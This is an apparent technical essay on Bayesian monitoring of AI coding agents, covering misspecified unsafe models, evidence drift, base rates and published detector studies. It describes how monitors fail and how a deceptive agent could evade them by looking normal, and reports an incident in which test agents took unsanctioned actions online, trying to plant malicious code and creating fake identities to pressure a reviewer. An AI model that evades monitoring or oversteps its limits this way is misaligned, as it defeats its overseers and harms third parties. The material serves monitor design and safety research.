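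However, the formula requires the p-value to be uniform when the null hypothesis is true, which is only possible with continuous data. The null hypothesis should also name a specific model, such as a fixed 1% rate of network calls, rather than a range such as "at most 2%". Under the alternative, p-values must crowd towards zero in such a way that lowering the cut-off increases the share of p-values below it that are also below half of it.

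For the network-call count in the ten-step run, the p-value is 0.096 and the formula gives 0.61. This can't be a true lower bound on the Bayes factor here, because a constant policy has already given 0.219. If it were, a prior of 0.5 would make the probability of safety at least 0.38.

The main reason is that the number of network calls is a whole number. A safe agent makes exactly one call in ten steps with probability 0.091, and an agent that calls the network in a tenth of its steps makes exactly one with probability 0.387. This count alone gives a Bayes factor of 0.236. All runs with exactly one call share the p-value 0.096, so an unsafe policy can put much of its probability on that one value. The smooth density in the formula doesn't allow this. The remaining difference, from 0.236 to 0.219, comes from the reads, writes and test run.

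Vélez, Pérez and Pericchi (2022), in *From p-Values to Posterior Probabilities of Hypothesis*, adjust the formula for p-values that aren't uniform under the null hypothesis. They add a number ξ₀, which is 1 for a uniform p-value and higher when low p-values are rarer than they should be:

lowest Bayes factor = −e × ξ₀ × p^ξ₀ × ln p

With ξ₀ = 1.2, the bound for the ten-step run falls from 0.61 to 0.46, which is still above 0.236. Someone also has to estimate or derive ξ₀ for each test.

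The condition on how p-values concentrate near zero is more worrying for safety, because an unsafe agent can look more normal than a normal agent does. Ten reads in a row have a p-value of 1 on both the network-call and log-likelihood tests. The formula then gives a minimum Bayes factor of 1, which would mean the probability of safety can't fall below the prior, but comparing against an agent that only reads gives a Bayes factor of 0.006.

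Thorngren and colleagues found that astronomers who study the atmospheres of distant planets had been using the formula backwards. They took a Bayes factor between two models, solved for p, and reported the result in sigmas, a measure of significance based on the p-value. The original paper never suggests doing this, and the inverted formula generally overstates the evidence. For example, it converts a Bayes factor of 23 against the null model to three sigma, or a p-value of about 0.003, but with an even prior the null model still has a probability of 0.042.

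Nearly every paper on exoplanet atmospheres that used Bayes factors was affected by the error of converting them into p-values with an inverted formula. In a reanalysis of the planet WASP-39 b, the inverted formula gave 3.67 sigma for sulphur dioxide, while the probability of the model without sulphur dioxide was 0.0044. A safety monitor would make the same mistake if it converted a Bayes factor into a p-value and reported that as a false-alarm rate.

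### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* also looks for a worst case, but accounts for how plausible each theory is. Suppose the repository agent proposes to run the tests, and three theories differ on which database the test configuration points to.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposable copy | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
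| A database that staff share | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.075 |
| The live customer database | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

Adding up the products gives an ordinary Bayesian forecast of 0.134. The most pessimistic forecast would be 0.90. The paper's rule selects the theory with the largest product, here the shared database, and uses its probability of harm, 0.30, as an upper bound.

With enough independent observations from the same source, the true theory has the highest posterior. The chosen theory has at least as large a product of posterior and probability of harm as the true theory. Since its posterior is no higher than the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as high. The bound can fail before the true theory has the highest posterior. For example, if the configuration does point to the live database, the true probability of harm is 0.90, but the rule gives only 0.30.

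An agent's successive observations are rarely independent, so the paper gives another rule for dependent observations. The rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories assigns. The rule drops the live-database theory at α = 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.30, but keeps it at α = 0.04, which gives a bound of 0.90.

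If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which also limits the gambler's false alarms. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0005, so the rule has to keep some very improbable theories.

Both guarantees require the true theory to have a prior above zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. The paper gives the example of a fair coin where the only theories with a nonzero prior are that it favours heads and that it favours tails, by equal amounts. However many times the coin is tossed, the posterior keeps alternating between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. A monitor's posterior could be just as misleading if its list of policies omits the true unsafe one.

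Predicting harm also differs from judging whether an agent is safe. Each theory gives harm a probability that depends on the proposed action, whereas the statement "this agent is unsafe" is true under every unsafe theory and false under the safe one. If a monitor applied the largest-product rule to that statement, the product would be zero for the safe theory and positive for any unsafe theory that could have produced the run. The monitor would therefore choose an unsafe theory every time and report an upper bound of 1.

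The rule with α is more useful, but only for ruling theories out. Suppose the monitor considers the normal model and the thief model, each with a prior of 0.5. If it accepts a 5% chance of error, it can set α just below 0.025. After 100 steps that match the normal model, the thief's posterior is about 0.0008, which is below α. The monitor can therefore rule out this particular thief, but not unsafe agents in general.

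Predicting harm also requires information about which outcomes are harmful, which records of safe runs alone don't provide. The paper leaves building a source of this information to future work.

### The cost of caution

The usual complaint about worst-case bounds is that they stop agents from doing useful work. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* lists this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The paper suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

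Its experiment used a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options for up to 25 turns, and an explosion ended the game if a reward exceeded a threshold. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated probability of harm was too high. With α close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, it performed much like an ordinary Bayesian forecast, which averages the theories, sometimes with more deaths and sometimes with fewer. The guarantee therefore gave little practical advantage over that forecast, at least in this game.

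The complaint applies even more strongly to the bound over constant policies. This bound can't exceed the prior, so a company that started with a prior of 0.9 and required the bound to reach 0.99 would stop every agent, no matter how long it had behaved well. More data doesn't help, because by a standard approximation for long runs, the lowest Bayes factor for a safe agent is typically about 0.3, whether the run has a thousand steps or a million.

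A bound that can't rise when an agent behaves well is of little use for deciding which agents to trust, even though some caution is reasonable when a mistake could be disastrous. The designer can fix this by excluding unsafe policies that are almost the same as the normal one. Suppose the class contains only policies that make a network call in at least 5% of steps. After 100 steps that match the normal model, the Bayes factor is at least 11.9, which raises the lower bound from a prior of 0.9 to 0.99. However, the bound no longer covers unsafe policies that make network calls less often.

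## How errors in the two models build up over a long trajectory

In Bayesian monitoring, a long run of observations can make up for a poor prior. If the prior odds are wrong by a factor of 100, that error stays the same size as the run gets longer, while the evidence can reach a factor of millions. Shalizi (2009) notes in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that subjective priors are less of a worry if people who start from different ones soon reach the same posterior. A defender of Bayesian monitoring might admit that the unsafe model is a guess and reply that more observation will correct that too.

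Observing an agent also reveals its behaviour quickly when the list of candidate behaviours includes the true one. In an experiment in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015), a program played simple repeated games against an opponent and had ten candidate descriptions of the opponent's behaviour, one of them correct. It often identified the correct description after three to five rounds, and in most cases after fewer than 20.

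Unlike an error in the prior, an error in the unsafe model enters the calculation again at every step, so observing more of the trajectory can make the answer worse.

### Which way the evidence drifts

Each action adds log(π_N / π_U) to the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Let q be the agent's true policy, which may differ from both models. The average change per step is

sum over actions a of q(a) × log[π_N(a) / π_U(a)]

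Adding and subtracting log q(a) inside the sum splits this into two familiar quantities:

average change per step = KL(q, π_U) − KL(q, π_N)

Here KL(q, π) is the KL divergence from the agent's true policy q to a model π, which is how much log-likelihood the model loses per step, on average, compared with the true policy. The Bayes factor drifts towards safety if the normal model has the smaller divergence, and towards danger if the unsafe model does. Over a long enough run, the posterior settles on the model with the smaller divergence, even if both are badly wrong.

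Suppose the repository agent is the password thief and takes its four actions with probabilities 0.55, 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10. If the unsafe model is correct, its divergence from the agent's true behaviour is zero. Evidence that the agent is unsafe then grows by the thief's divergence from the normal model, which is 0.145 nats per step (a nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural).

The thief's divergence from the uniform model is 0.235 nats. A monitor that uses the uniform model therefore gains 0.235 − 0.145 = 0.090 nats of evidence for *safety* per step. After 100 steps in the thief's usual proportions, the Bayes factor is about 8,000 in favour of safety, which raises the probability of safety from 0.5 to 0.9999. The thief makes ten times as many network calls as a safe agent, but it still looks more like a safe agent than like a random one. (The model that averages over constant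 policies avoids this error, because it learns the thief's habits during the run.)

The table gives the average change per step for three agents, including the more single-minded thief that reads in 80% of its steps. Positive numbers are evidence of safety.

| Agent's true policy | Uniform unsafe model | Thief as unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.412 | +0.072 |
| Thief | +0.090 | −0.145 |
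| Single-minded thief | +0.591 | +0.026 |

With the uniform model, evidence of safety builds up faster for the single-minded thief than for a safe agent. For an agent with the ordinary thief's mix of other actions, the drift would be towards "unsafe" only if more than 12% of its steps were network calls.

An unsafe agent might also behave exactly like a safe one, for instance while it waits for an opportunity. A correct model of this agent is identical to the normal model, so every ratio is 1 and the run gives no evidence, however long it is. If the monitor uses the uniform model instead, it wrongly adds 0.412 nats per step in favour of safety.

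### When the rule holds

For independent observations, the drift rule goes back to a 1966 paper by Berk. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives conditions for a finite list of models. Each model must have a prior above zero and a finite divergence from the truth, and one must be closer to the truth than all the others. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to infinite collections of models. *An inferential measure of dependence between two systems using Bayesian model comparison* (2024) shows that when the observer estimates the models' parameters from the data, the log-likelihood ratio is still roughly proportional to the number of observations, and the difference in divergences still determines its sign.

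The finite divergence condition excludes models that give zero probability to something the agent does. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* gives an example of a player who alternates between left and right. The observer's only candidates are a player who always goes right and one who repeats left, right, right. By the third move, each candidate model has given zero probability to a move the player made, so both have a likelihood of zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Giving every action at least a small probability under every model avoids this.

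For an agent whose behaviour depends on the state, the divergences are averages over the states it visits. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose own actions affect what they observe, and finds that the closest model can depend on the mix of actions they take. The monitor has a similar problem, because the agent's actions affect which states it visits. If the agent never opens a password file, the monitor can't observe what it would do after reading one, so a model that is wrong only about that situation is not penalised.

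### Near certainty about the wrong thing

Individual runs vary around the average drift. For a thief judged against the uniform model, the log Bayes factor after 100 steps has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 12, so by chance the evidence still correctly points towards danger in nearly a quarter of runs. After 1,000 steps this happens in only about 1% of runs, so longer observation makes a correct answer less likely.

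If unsafe agents chose at random, at most one in 8,000 unsafe runs would produce a Bayes factor of 8,000 or more in favour of safety. But the thief produces one that large in about half of its 100-step runs. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence only if one of the two models is right, and its size doesn't show whether either is.

When two wrong models are equally far from the truth, the average drift is zero, but the posterior can still become extreme. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives the example of a fair coin that the observer believes lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. A surplus of only four heads or tails makes the observer more than 99% sure of one model. After 100 tosses, the chance of a surplus at least that large is about 76%.

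Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found the same false confidence in published research, in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* One of their cases was a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, in which one model had a posterior probability of 0.99. They made 1,000 artificial data sets by resampling blocks of the original data and repeated the comparison on each. In 35% of these data sets, one model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level across the data sets.

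Oelrich and colleagues then used mathematically tractable regression models to work out why the log Bayes factor varies so much between samples. The variance rises with the distance between the two models' best approximations. How wrong the models are has no direct effect, although very wrong models have more room to differ from each other. The variance also rises when the models have flexibility they don't share, or when they underestimate how variable the data are. They warn against representing a wide range of possibilities by a few models placed far apart, which is what a monitor with one model of normal behaviour and one uniform model does.

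Resampling would also take little compute as a check for a monitor. With the thief's 100 steps and the uniform model, the resampled log Bayes factors would mostly fall between −15 and 33. A reviewer who saw that range beside the figure of 0.9999 would know not to rely on the 0.9999.

### When the normal model is wrong

The normal model also contains errors, and the largest are likely to concern rare actions. Thousands of recorded runs are enough to estimate the overall rate of network calls quite well, but the monitor needs the rate in a particular state, which may occur only a hundred times in those runs. If the true rate there is 1%, there is a 37% chance that the records for that state include no network calls, and the designer then has to pick some small number for the rate.

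Suppose the designer picks 0.001 instead of 0.01. The likelihood of the ten-step run under the normal model falls by a factor of ten, and the Bayes factor against the uniform model falls from 4.28 to about 0.43, or 0.46 if the other three actions share the spare probability. With a prior of 0.5, the probability of safety falls from 0.81 to about 0.3, so a mistake of less than one percentage point in the probability of one action reverses the verdict.

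Against the uniform model, a safe agent soon recovers from this, because the error loses it only 0.014 nats per step and its advantage over that model is 0.412. It doesn't recover against the averaging model, which learns the safe agent's true habits, including its rate of network calls, and so ends up closer to the truth than the faulty normal model. If a safe agent keeps exactly to its usual proportions, the Bayes factor in favour of safety is about 180 after 100 steps, below 1 by step 700, and about 0.02 after 1,000 steps.

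A monitor that combines an adaptable unsafe model with a single fixed normal model will classify every agent as unsafe if it runs for long enough, because no normal model is exactly right. This is a serious objection to the design. The designer can delay the false alarms by collecting more safe records. A better remedy is to let the normal model vary too, by averaging over all the policies that fit the safe records reasonably well or, in a betting test, by requiring bets to be fair over a range of probabilities. But a wider normal model makes it harder to detect an unsafe agent whose behaviour is only slightly abnormal.

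### When several steps are one decision

Suppose the agent tries to download a package, the server doesn't respond, and the agent tries four more times. The log then contains five network calls. With the thief as the unsafe model, each call adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, of evidence against the agent. If we count the calls separately, they add 11.5 nats, which divides the odds of safety by 100,000. But the retries followed almost automatically from a single decision to use the network, so counting all five calls as one decision adds only 2.3 nats and divides the odds by 10.

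Suppose a run has 100 steps, of which five are these calls and the other 95 are in the usual proportions for a safe agent. With a prior of 0.5, the probability that the agent is safe is 0.08 if the monitor counts the calls separately and 0.999 if it counts them as one.

Runs like this needn't be unusual. If all of a safe agent's network calls came in bursts of five, with the overall rate still 1%, about one 100-step run in six would contain five calls. Under a model that treats the steps as independent, the chance of five or more is about one in 290. Oelrich and colleagues identified this failure to allow for variability. They resampled their economic data in blocks to avoid it, because resampling single steps would have broken up the bursts.

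The error comes from using the same four probabilities at every step. Multiplying the ratios is a correct use of Bayes' rule if each probability takes the history into account. After a failed download, a safe agent and a thief would both probably retry, so the ratio for a retry should be close to 1. The designer can correct the error by including the result of the last call in the state.

Other kinds of dependence are harder to put into the state. Shalizi gives the example of a process that produces zeros and ones, with the ones always in blocks of even length. An observer who looks back a fixed number of steps can't always tell whether the current block can end yet, because it may have started before those steps, so every model with a fixed memory is wrong. Shalizi proves that, under some technical conditions, the posterior still concentrates on the models whose divergence from the truth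 grows most slowly. One condition is that each model's average log-likelihood per step approaches a limit. The conditions also concern how the prior fits the process that generates the data, so a designer can't guarantee convergence by choosing the prior carefully.

Dependence in the data is still a problem when we test the normal model alone. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that methods for criticising a single model usually assume independent data. Related tests drop this assumption but require the process to be stable over time, which is also unlikely when agents interact.

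### When the environment changes

A change in the environment, such as an attacker altering the server, can stop the environment factors from cancelling in the Bayes factor. It can also make the normal model out of date. For example, during a long server outage, a safe agent might make network calls in 10% of its steps. If the log doesn't show the outage, the agent may be indistinguishable from the thief, and evidence against it will build up at 0.145 nats per step until the server comes back.

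The monitor could detect this from the environment factors it discarded. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) trained five neural networks to predict a simulated robot's next state from its current state and action. They used 50 normal runs and raised an alarm when the predictions became too inaccurate. They tested the method on four control tasks by changing the simulated world partway through a run, for example by making the robot's body heavier or pushing on one of its parts.

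With severe changes, a disturbed step had a higher prediction error than an undisturbed one between 85% and 96% of the time, depending on the task. With changes of about 1%, this fell to between 47% and 58%, which is close to chance. Haider and colleagues consider this acceptable because such small changes hardly affected how well the robot performed. On one task, balancing a pole on a cart, the robot corrected for the severe changes so well that its score fell by only 2%, but the method still detected them. Most of the methods they compared it with did little better than chance on that task, because the robot stayed in familiar states.

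They also had to set the alarm threshold without any disturbed runs. On three tasks, the highest error in a reserved set of normal runs worked fairly well as the threshold. The fourth task had runs of 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200, so its reserved data contained more rare, large errors. The highest error was therefore too high, and the average error worked better. A threshold set at the worst value in the safe records will probably become more lenient as the records grow.

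A monitor could use a detector like this to decide when to suspend its judgement. Haider and colleagues note that how to respond after a detection is a separate decision, and one example is handing control to a human operator.

### Noticing that no model fits

A monitor could also check whether either model fits the run. After 100 steps in the thief's usual proportions, the uniform model gives a probability of safety of 0.9999. But the run contains ten network calls, and the chance of a safe agent making that many is less than one in ten million. Together, these two numbers are a strong reason to suspect that the agent was neither normal nor random.

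*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) adds a check of this kind to a Bayesian agent and calls the result ℵ-IPOMDP. The main test is a bargaining game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver assumes the sender is one of three types. One type makes random offers, and the other two try to keep as much as they can above a minimum.

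The actual sender is none of these types, and it can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It opens with a generous offer, which the two selfish types would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. Rejecting offers can't influence a random sender, so the receiver's best policy is to accept every offer. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Low offers don't reveal the deception, because a random sender is as likely to make them as any other offer. The sender keeps between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expects.

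The ℵ-IPOMDP receiver makes two further checks on each type. It compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, a standard file-compression program, and compares the result with simulated sequences from that type. Random offers compress poorly, so a sequence that compresses too well probably isn't random. The receiver also checks whether its total earnings are within the range it expects from that type. If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. If all three types fail, the receiver rejects every later offer, which reduces both players' earnings.

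These checks reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender knew about them, so it varied its offers to make them compress less well and made enough higher offers to keep the receiver's total within bounds. The checks therefore limited the deception without exposing the sender's real type.

With strict settings, the checks also made the receiver mistake genuinely random senders for impostors and lose income by refusing to deal with them. Against one of the deceptive senders, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. No setting was best against every sender. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary error in the receiver's models could also set off the checks. A safety monitor with this problem would stop safe agents.

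In the bargaining game, the sender gained by seeming random because the random type was the harmless one. An agent watched by a monitor with a uniform unsafe model gains by seeming *less* random, which is easier because it only has to do some ordinary work. The second check is still useful there, because to pass it a thief would have to bring its rate of network calls down towards 1%, which would slow the theft even if the monitor never caught it.

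### Measuring the drift

The disagreement over whether more observation helps is partly empirical, because a designer can measure the drift. The designer can first reserve some safe runs that were not used to build the normal model, then plot their log Bayes factor against the number of steps, which should rise. If it levels off and then falls, the unsafe model fits the behaviour of safe agents better than the normal model does, and longer runs will produce more false accusations.

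The other half of the measurement needs agents that behave unsafely, and real ones are not available. Instead, several people could each write an unsafe policy without seeing the monitor's unsafe model, and run it in a simulated repository. The test would be circular if the person who designed that model also wrote the policies. For each policy, the log Bayes factor should fall as the run gets longer. If it rises, more observation makes the monitor worse at detecting that kind of agent.

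The runs would not have to be very long. For the thief and the uniform model, the log Bayes factor changes by an average of 0.090 per step, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the drift would reach twice its standard error after roughly 740 steps. If the drift had the right sign for every policy, including some designed to look normal, the case for trusting long runs would be much stronger. A single policy with the wrong sign would refute the general claim that observation corrects a poor unsafe model, and the uniform model already gives the wrong sign for the thief.

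## How the prior and the rarity of unsafe runs affect the answer

Even a monitor with a perfect model of unsafe behaviour needs a prior probability that the agent is safe. Most of the examples so far have used 0.5, but realistic priors are probably much higher, because no company would deploy agents if it thought half of them were unsafe. The table gives the probability of safety for two runs as the prior rises.

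| Prior | Ten-step run, uniform model | Ten-step run, thief model | Eight reads and two network calls, thief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.999 | 0.9998 | 0.996 | 0.95 |

At a prior of 0.5, whether the agent is judged safe after the ten-step run depends on the choice of unsafe model. At 0.99, the agent is probably safe under either model, and even two network calls in ten steps leave it more likely safe than not. At 0.999, the probability that the agent is *unsafe* after the ten-step run is still 18 times as high under the thief model (0.43%) as under the uniform model (0.02%). A company that would pause an agent over a one-in-500 chance of theft would therefore pause this one under the thief model but not under the uniform model.

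### How long the evidence takes to outweigh the prior

If the unsafe model is right, a long run can outweigh a prior that strongly favours safety. For the password thief, evidence of danger accumulates at 0.145 nats per step. The probability of safety falls to 0.5 when this evidence equals the logarithm of the prior odds of safety. That takes about 32 steps (log(99)/0.145) on average from a prior of 0.99, and about 48 from 0.999.

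Each tenfold increase in the prior odds adds only 16 steps, so about 95 steps would overturn even a prior of 0.999999.

The monitor's estimate varies a lot between individual thieves, however, because nearly all the evidence comes from network calls. With a prior of 0.999, a thief must make about five calls in its first 48 steps before the monitor rates it as more likely unsafe than safe, and only about half of thieves do. After 100 steps, the monitor would still rate around 12% of all thieves as probably safe.

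The evidence can also arrive too late. A monitor that waits for five network calls will often detect the theft after it has happened, because a single call may be enough to send the passwords out. With a prior of 0.5, the monitor would have flagged the agent at its first or second call, but it would also have flagged many safe agents that early.

### Why most alarms are false when unsafe runs are rare

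The prior can start from the base rate, the share of runs in which the agent is unsafe. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is unsafe, and that an alarm goes off in 90% of unsafe runs and 1% of safe ones. In a million runs, the alarm flags 900 of the 1,000 unsafe runs and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones. Of the 10,890 alarms, 900 are therefore correct, or about 8%.

Most people guess a much higher figure because they look at the alarm's accuracy and forget how rare unsafe runs are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out its consequences for software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Only two records in 100,000 at such a site come from an intrusion.

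At that base rate, if a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still correct. But if it wrongly flags one innocent record in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are correct, even if it catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be. He found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, but research on power stations and similar plants suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time.

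The repository agent's monitor has the same problem. Catching all the unsafe runs instead of 90% would raise the share of correct alarms from 8% to only 9%. To make half the alarms correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.09%.

The base rate also depends on whether the monitor judges whole runs or single steps. If every run has 100 steps and one run in 1,000 is unsafe because of a single harmful step, then one step in 100,000 is harmful, which is close to the rate at Axelsson's imaginary site. A monitor that judges each step separately therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one that judges whole runs.

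When no alarm goes off, the probability that the run is safe is 0.9999, only slightly above the prior of 0.999. An alarm that never went off for any run would leave the probability at 0.999.

### A test of detectors on rare attacks

This problem often doesn't show up in published tests of agent monitors, because roughly half of their test runs are unsafe. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors, including those of *TrajAD* and *Trajectory Guard*. A hijacked agent is one that has followed instructions an attacker planted in something it read, such as an email. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in these evaluations, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

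They then tested several detectors themselves and calculated how many alerts would be correct if attacks were rare. One detector applied logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to the tools the agent called and features such as the length of the run. Given an attacked run and a harmless one, it scored the attacked run higher 88% of the time. But if 2% of runs were attacked, it would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one.

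The table includes a neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls, and AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released. AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. The last column applies the same calculation to the base rate of one in 1,000.

| Detector | Attacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Correct alerts at 2% attacks | Correct alerts at 0.1% attacks |
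|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Neural network | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90% | 17% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% | 2.3% |

The figures for the first two detectors come from synthetic runs in AgentDrift, and those for AlignmentCheck come from recorded runs in AgentDojo. The results depend heavily on which collection is used. On AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31% of harmless runs, and only 5.4% of its alerts would be correct at a 2% attack rate.

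The share of alerts that are correct depends as much on the kind of harmless run as on the number of attacks. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of those that AgentDrift includes as hard cases. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts would be correct if all harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard. Two companies with the same attack rate and the same monitor could therefore get very different shares of false alerts if their harmless runs differ.

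False-alarm rates also changed when the agent used unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of some tools from the detectors at test time, as if the company had added new ones. With every name hidden, the neural network flagged 74% of harmless runs instead of 4.5%. At a 2% attack rate, fewer than 3% of its alerts could then be correct, even if it caught every attack. Its training data had contained no unknown tools, so its response to one was arbitrary. Randomly hiding tool names during training kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7%.

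Once about half the tools were unfamiliar, the more elaborate detectors also lost their advantage over a simpler one that ignored tool names. A monitor chosen for its score on familiar tasks may therefore not be the best one when many of the tools are new.

The detectors trained on AgentDrift were no better than chance on AgentDojo. One detector that was given the full text of each run was almost perfect within either collection, but only by relying on features specific to that collection. On AgentDrift it relied on traces of how the runs were generated, such as the text "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs and 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo it relied largely on a few fixed phrases in the attacks. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, ranked AgentDojo runs correctly 93% of the time, though Meta had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined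 it there.

The study had only 392 harmless runs from AgentDojo, assumed a 2% attack rate, and did not test attackers who adapted to the detectors. Its trained detectors all learned from labelled attacks. A monitor that has only records of safe runs has less information, so it seems unlikely to catch as many attacks with fewer false alerts.

### Estimating the base rate from unlabelled runs

A company could try to estimate its own base rate from an archive of unlabelled runs. *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Perini, Bürkner and Klami, 2023) proposes a method for estimating the share of anomalies in such data. Ten anomaly detectors score every case. A statistical model then groups cases with similar scores and ranks the groups from most to least anomalous. The method assumes that each group is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous,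 and that a group can be anomalous only if every group ranked above it is too. It then gives a probability distribution for the share of anomalies.

On 22 data sets, the mean of this distribution was off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best of 21 other methods. The true share also fell inside the predicted ranges about as often as it should.

An error of 2.6 percentage points is small if 10% of cases are anomalous. It is far too large if only 0.1% are, because a typical estimate would then be 2.7%, and the company would expect 27 times as many unsafe runs as there are. The method also counts anomalous cases, which may be harmless.

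The user also has to state the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that more than 15% of the data are anomalies. Both default to 1%. Perini and colleagues found that changing these values made little difference to the estimated share on their data sets, all of which contained anomalies. But a company could not use the method to find out whether it has any unsafe runs, because it would have to supply the probability that it has none.

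Reviewing runs by hand is slower but requires fewer assumptions. Suppose staff pick 3,000 runs at random and find nothing unsafe. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, there would be only a 5% chance of the sample containing no unsafe runs, so the base rate is probably lower, provided the staff would recognise an unsafe run. The records used to build the normal model don't support the same conclusion if the company kept them because they were safe.

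### Carrying trust from one run to the next

The prior for a new run can also come from the agent's own history. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) does this for vehicles and roadside sensors that send observations to a central computer. The computer's trust in each one is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Its parameters α and β act as counts of good and bad evidence, and the average trust is α/(α + β).

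When the sensor reports an object that trusted sources also report, α goes up. When it misses an object that it should have seen, β goes up. The designer can give bad evidence extra weight, so that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. Between observations, both parameters drift back towards their starting values:

new α = (1 − ω) × old α + ω × starting α

and likewise for β, where ω sets the speed of the drift. This allows for the possibility that something has changed since the last observation.

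The drift limits how high trust can rise, so choosing the drift rate ω also sets the highest prior the monitor can reach. Suppose the repository agent starts with α = β = 1, each clean run adds 1 to α, and ω is 0.01. Then α never rises above 101, however many clean runs follow, and the average trust never exceeds 101/102, or about 0.99. Without the drift, 3,000 clean runs would raise it to 0.9997.

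Hallyburton and Pajic tested the method in simulated street scenes where one or two of four sensors were compromised after two seconds. Trust in those sensors soon fell. In one case, weighting the sensors' reports by trust removed 94% of the tracking error that the attack had added. The method relies on several sensors covering the same street, and Hallyburton and Pajic say that it becomes ineffective where few views overlap. A coding agent usually works alone, so its monitor would need another source of evidence for and against trusting it. The study shows how to carry a prior forward but leaves the choice of informative starting values to future work.

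### Using incidents from safety tests

Safety tests are the most direct source of evidence about unsafe behaviour, but their conditions are often unlike normal use. For example, the *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven AI models. In ten of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code.

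Ten of the 122 runs (8%) were unsafe, but the rate varied by model. Nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none were among the 44 with the other five models. A prior for a new agent would therefore depend on which of these models it most resembles.

The runs were not independent either. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Ten runs that influenced one another are weaker evidence about a rate than ten independent runs.

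The conditions also made such behaviour more likely. The testers had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as impossible within its limits. Some agents went beyond their limits even when they had what they needed. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

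The incident is still a good reason not to assign a prior of 0.9999 to an agent built on Mythos 5 that faces a very hard task with open internet access. It is much weaker evidence about how the same model behaves when fixing a spelling mistake, so a company might reasonably use different priors for different kinds of task.

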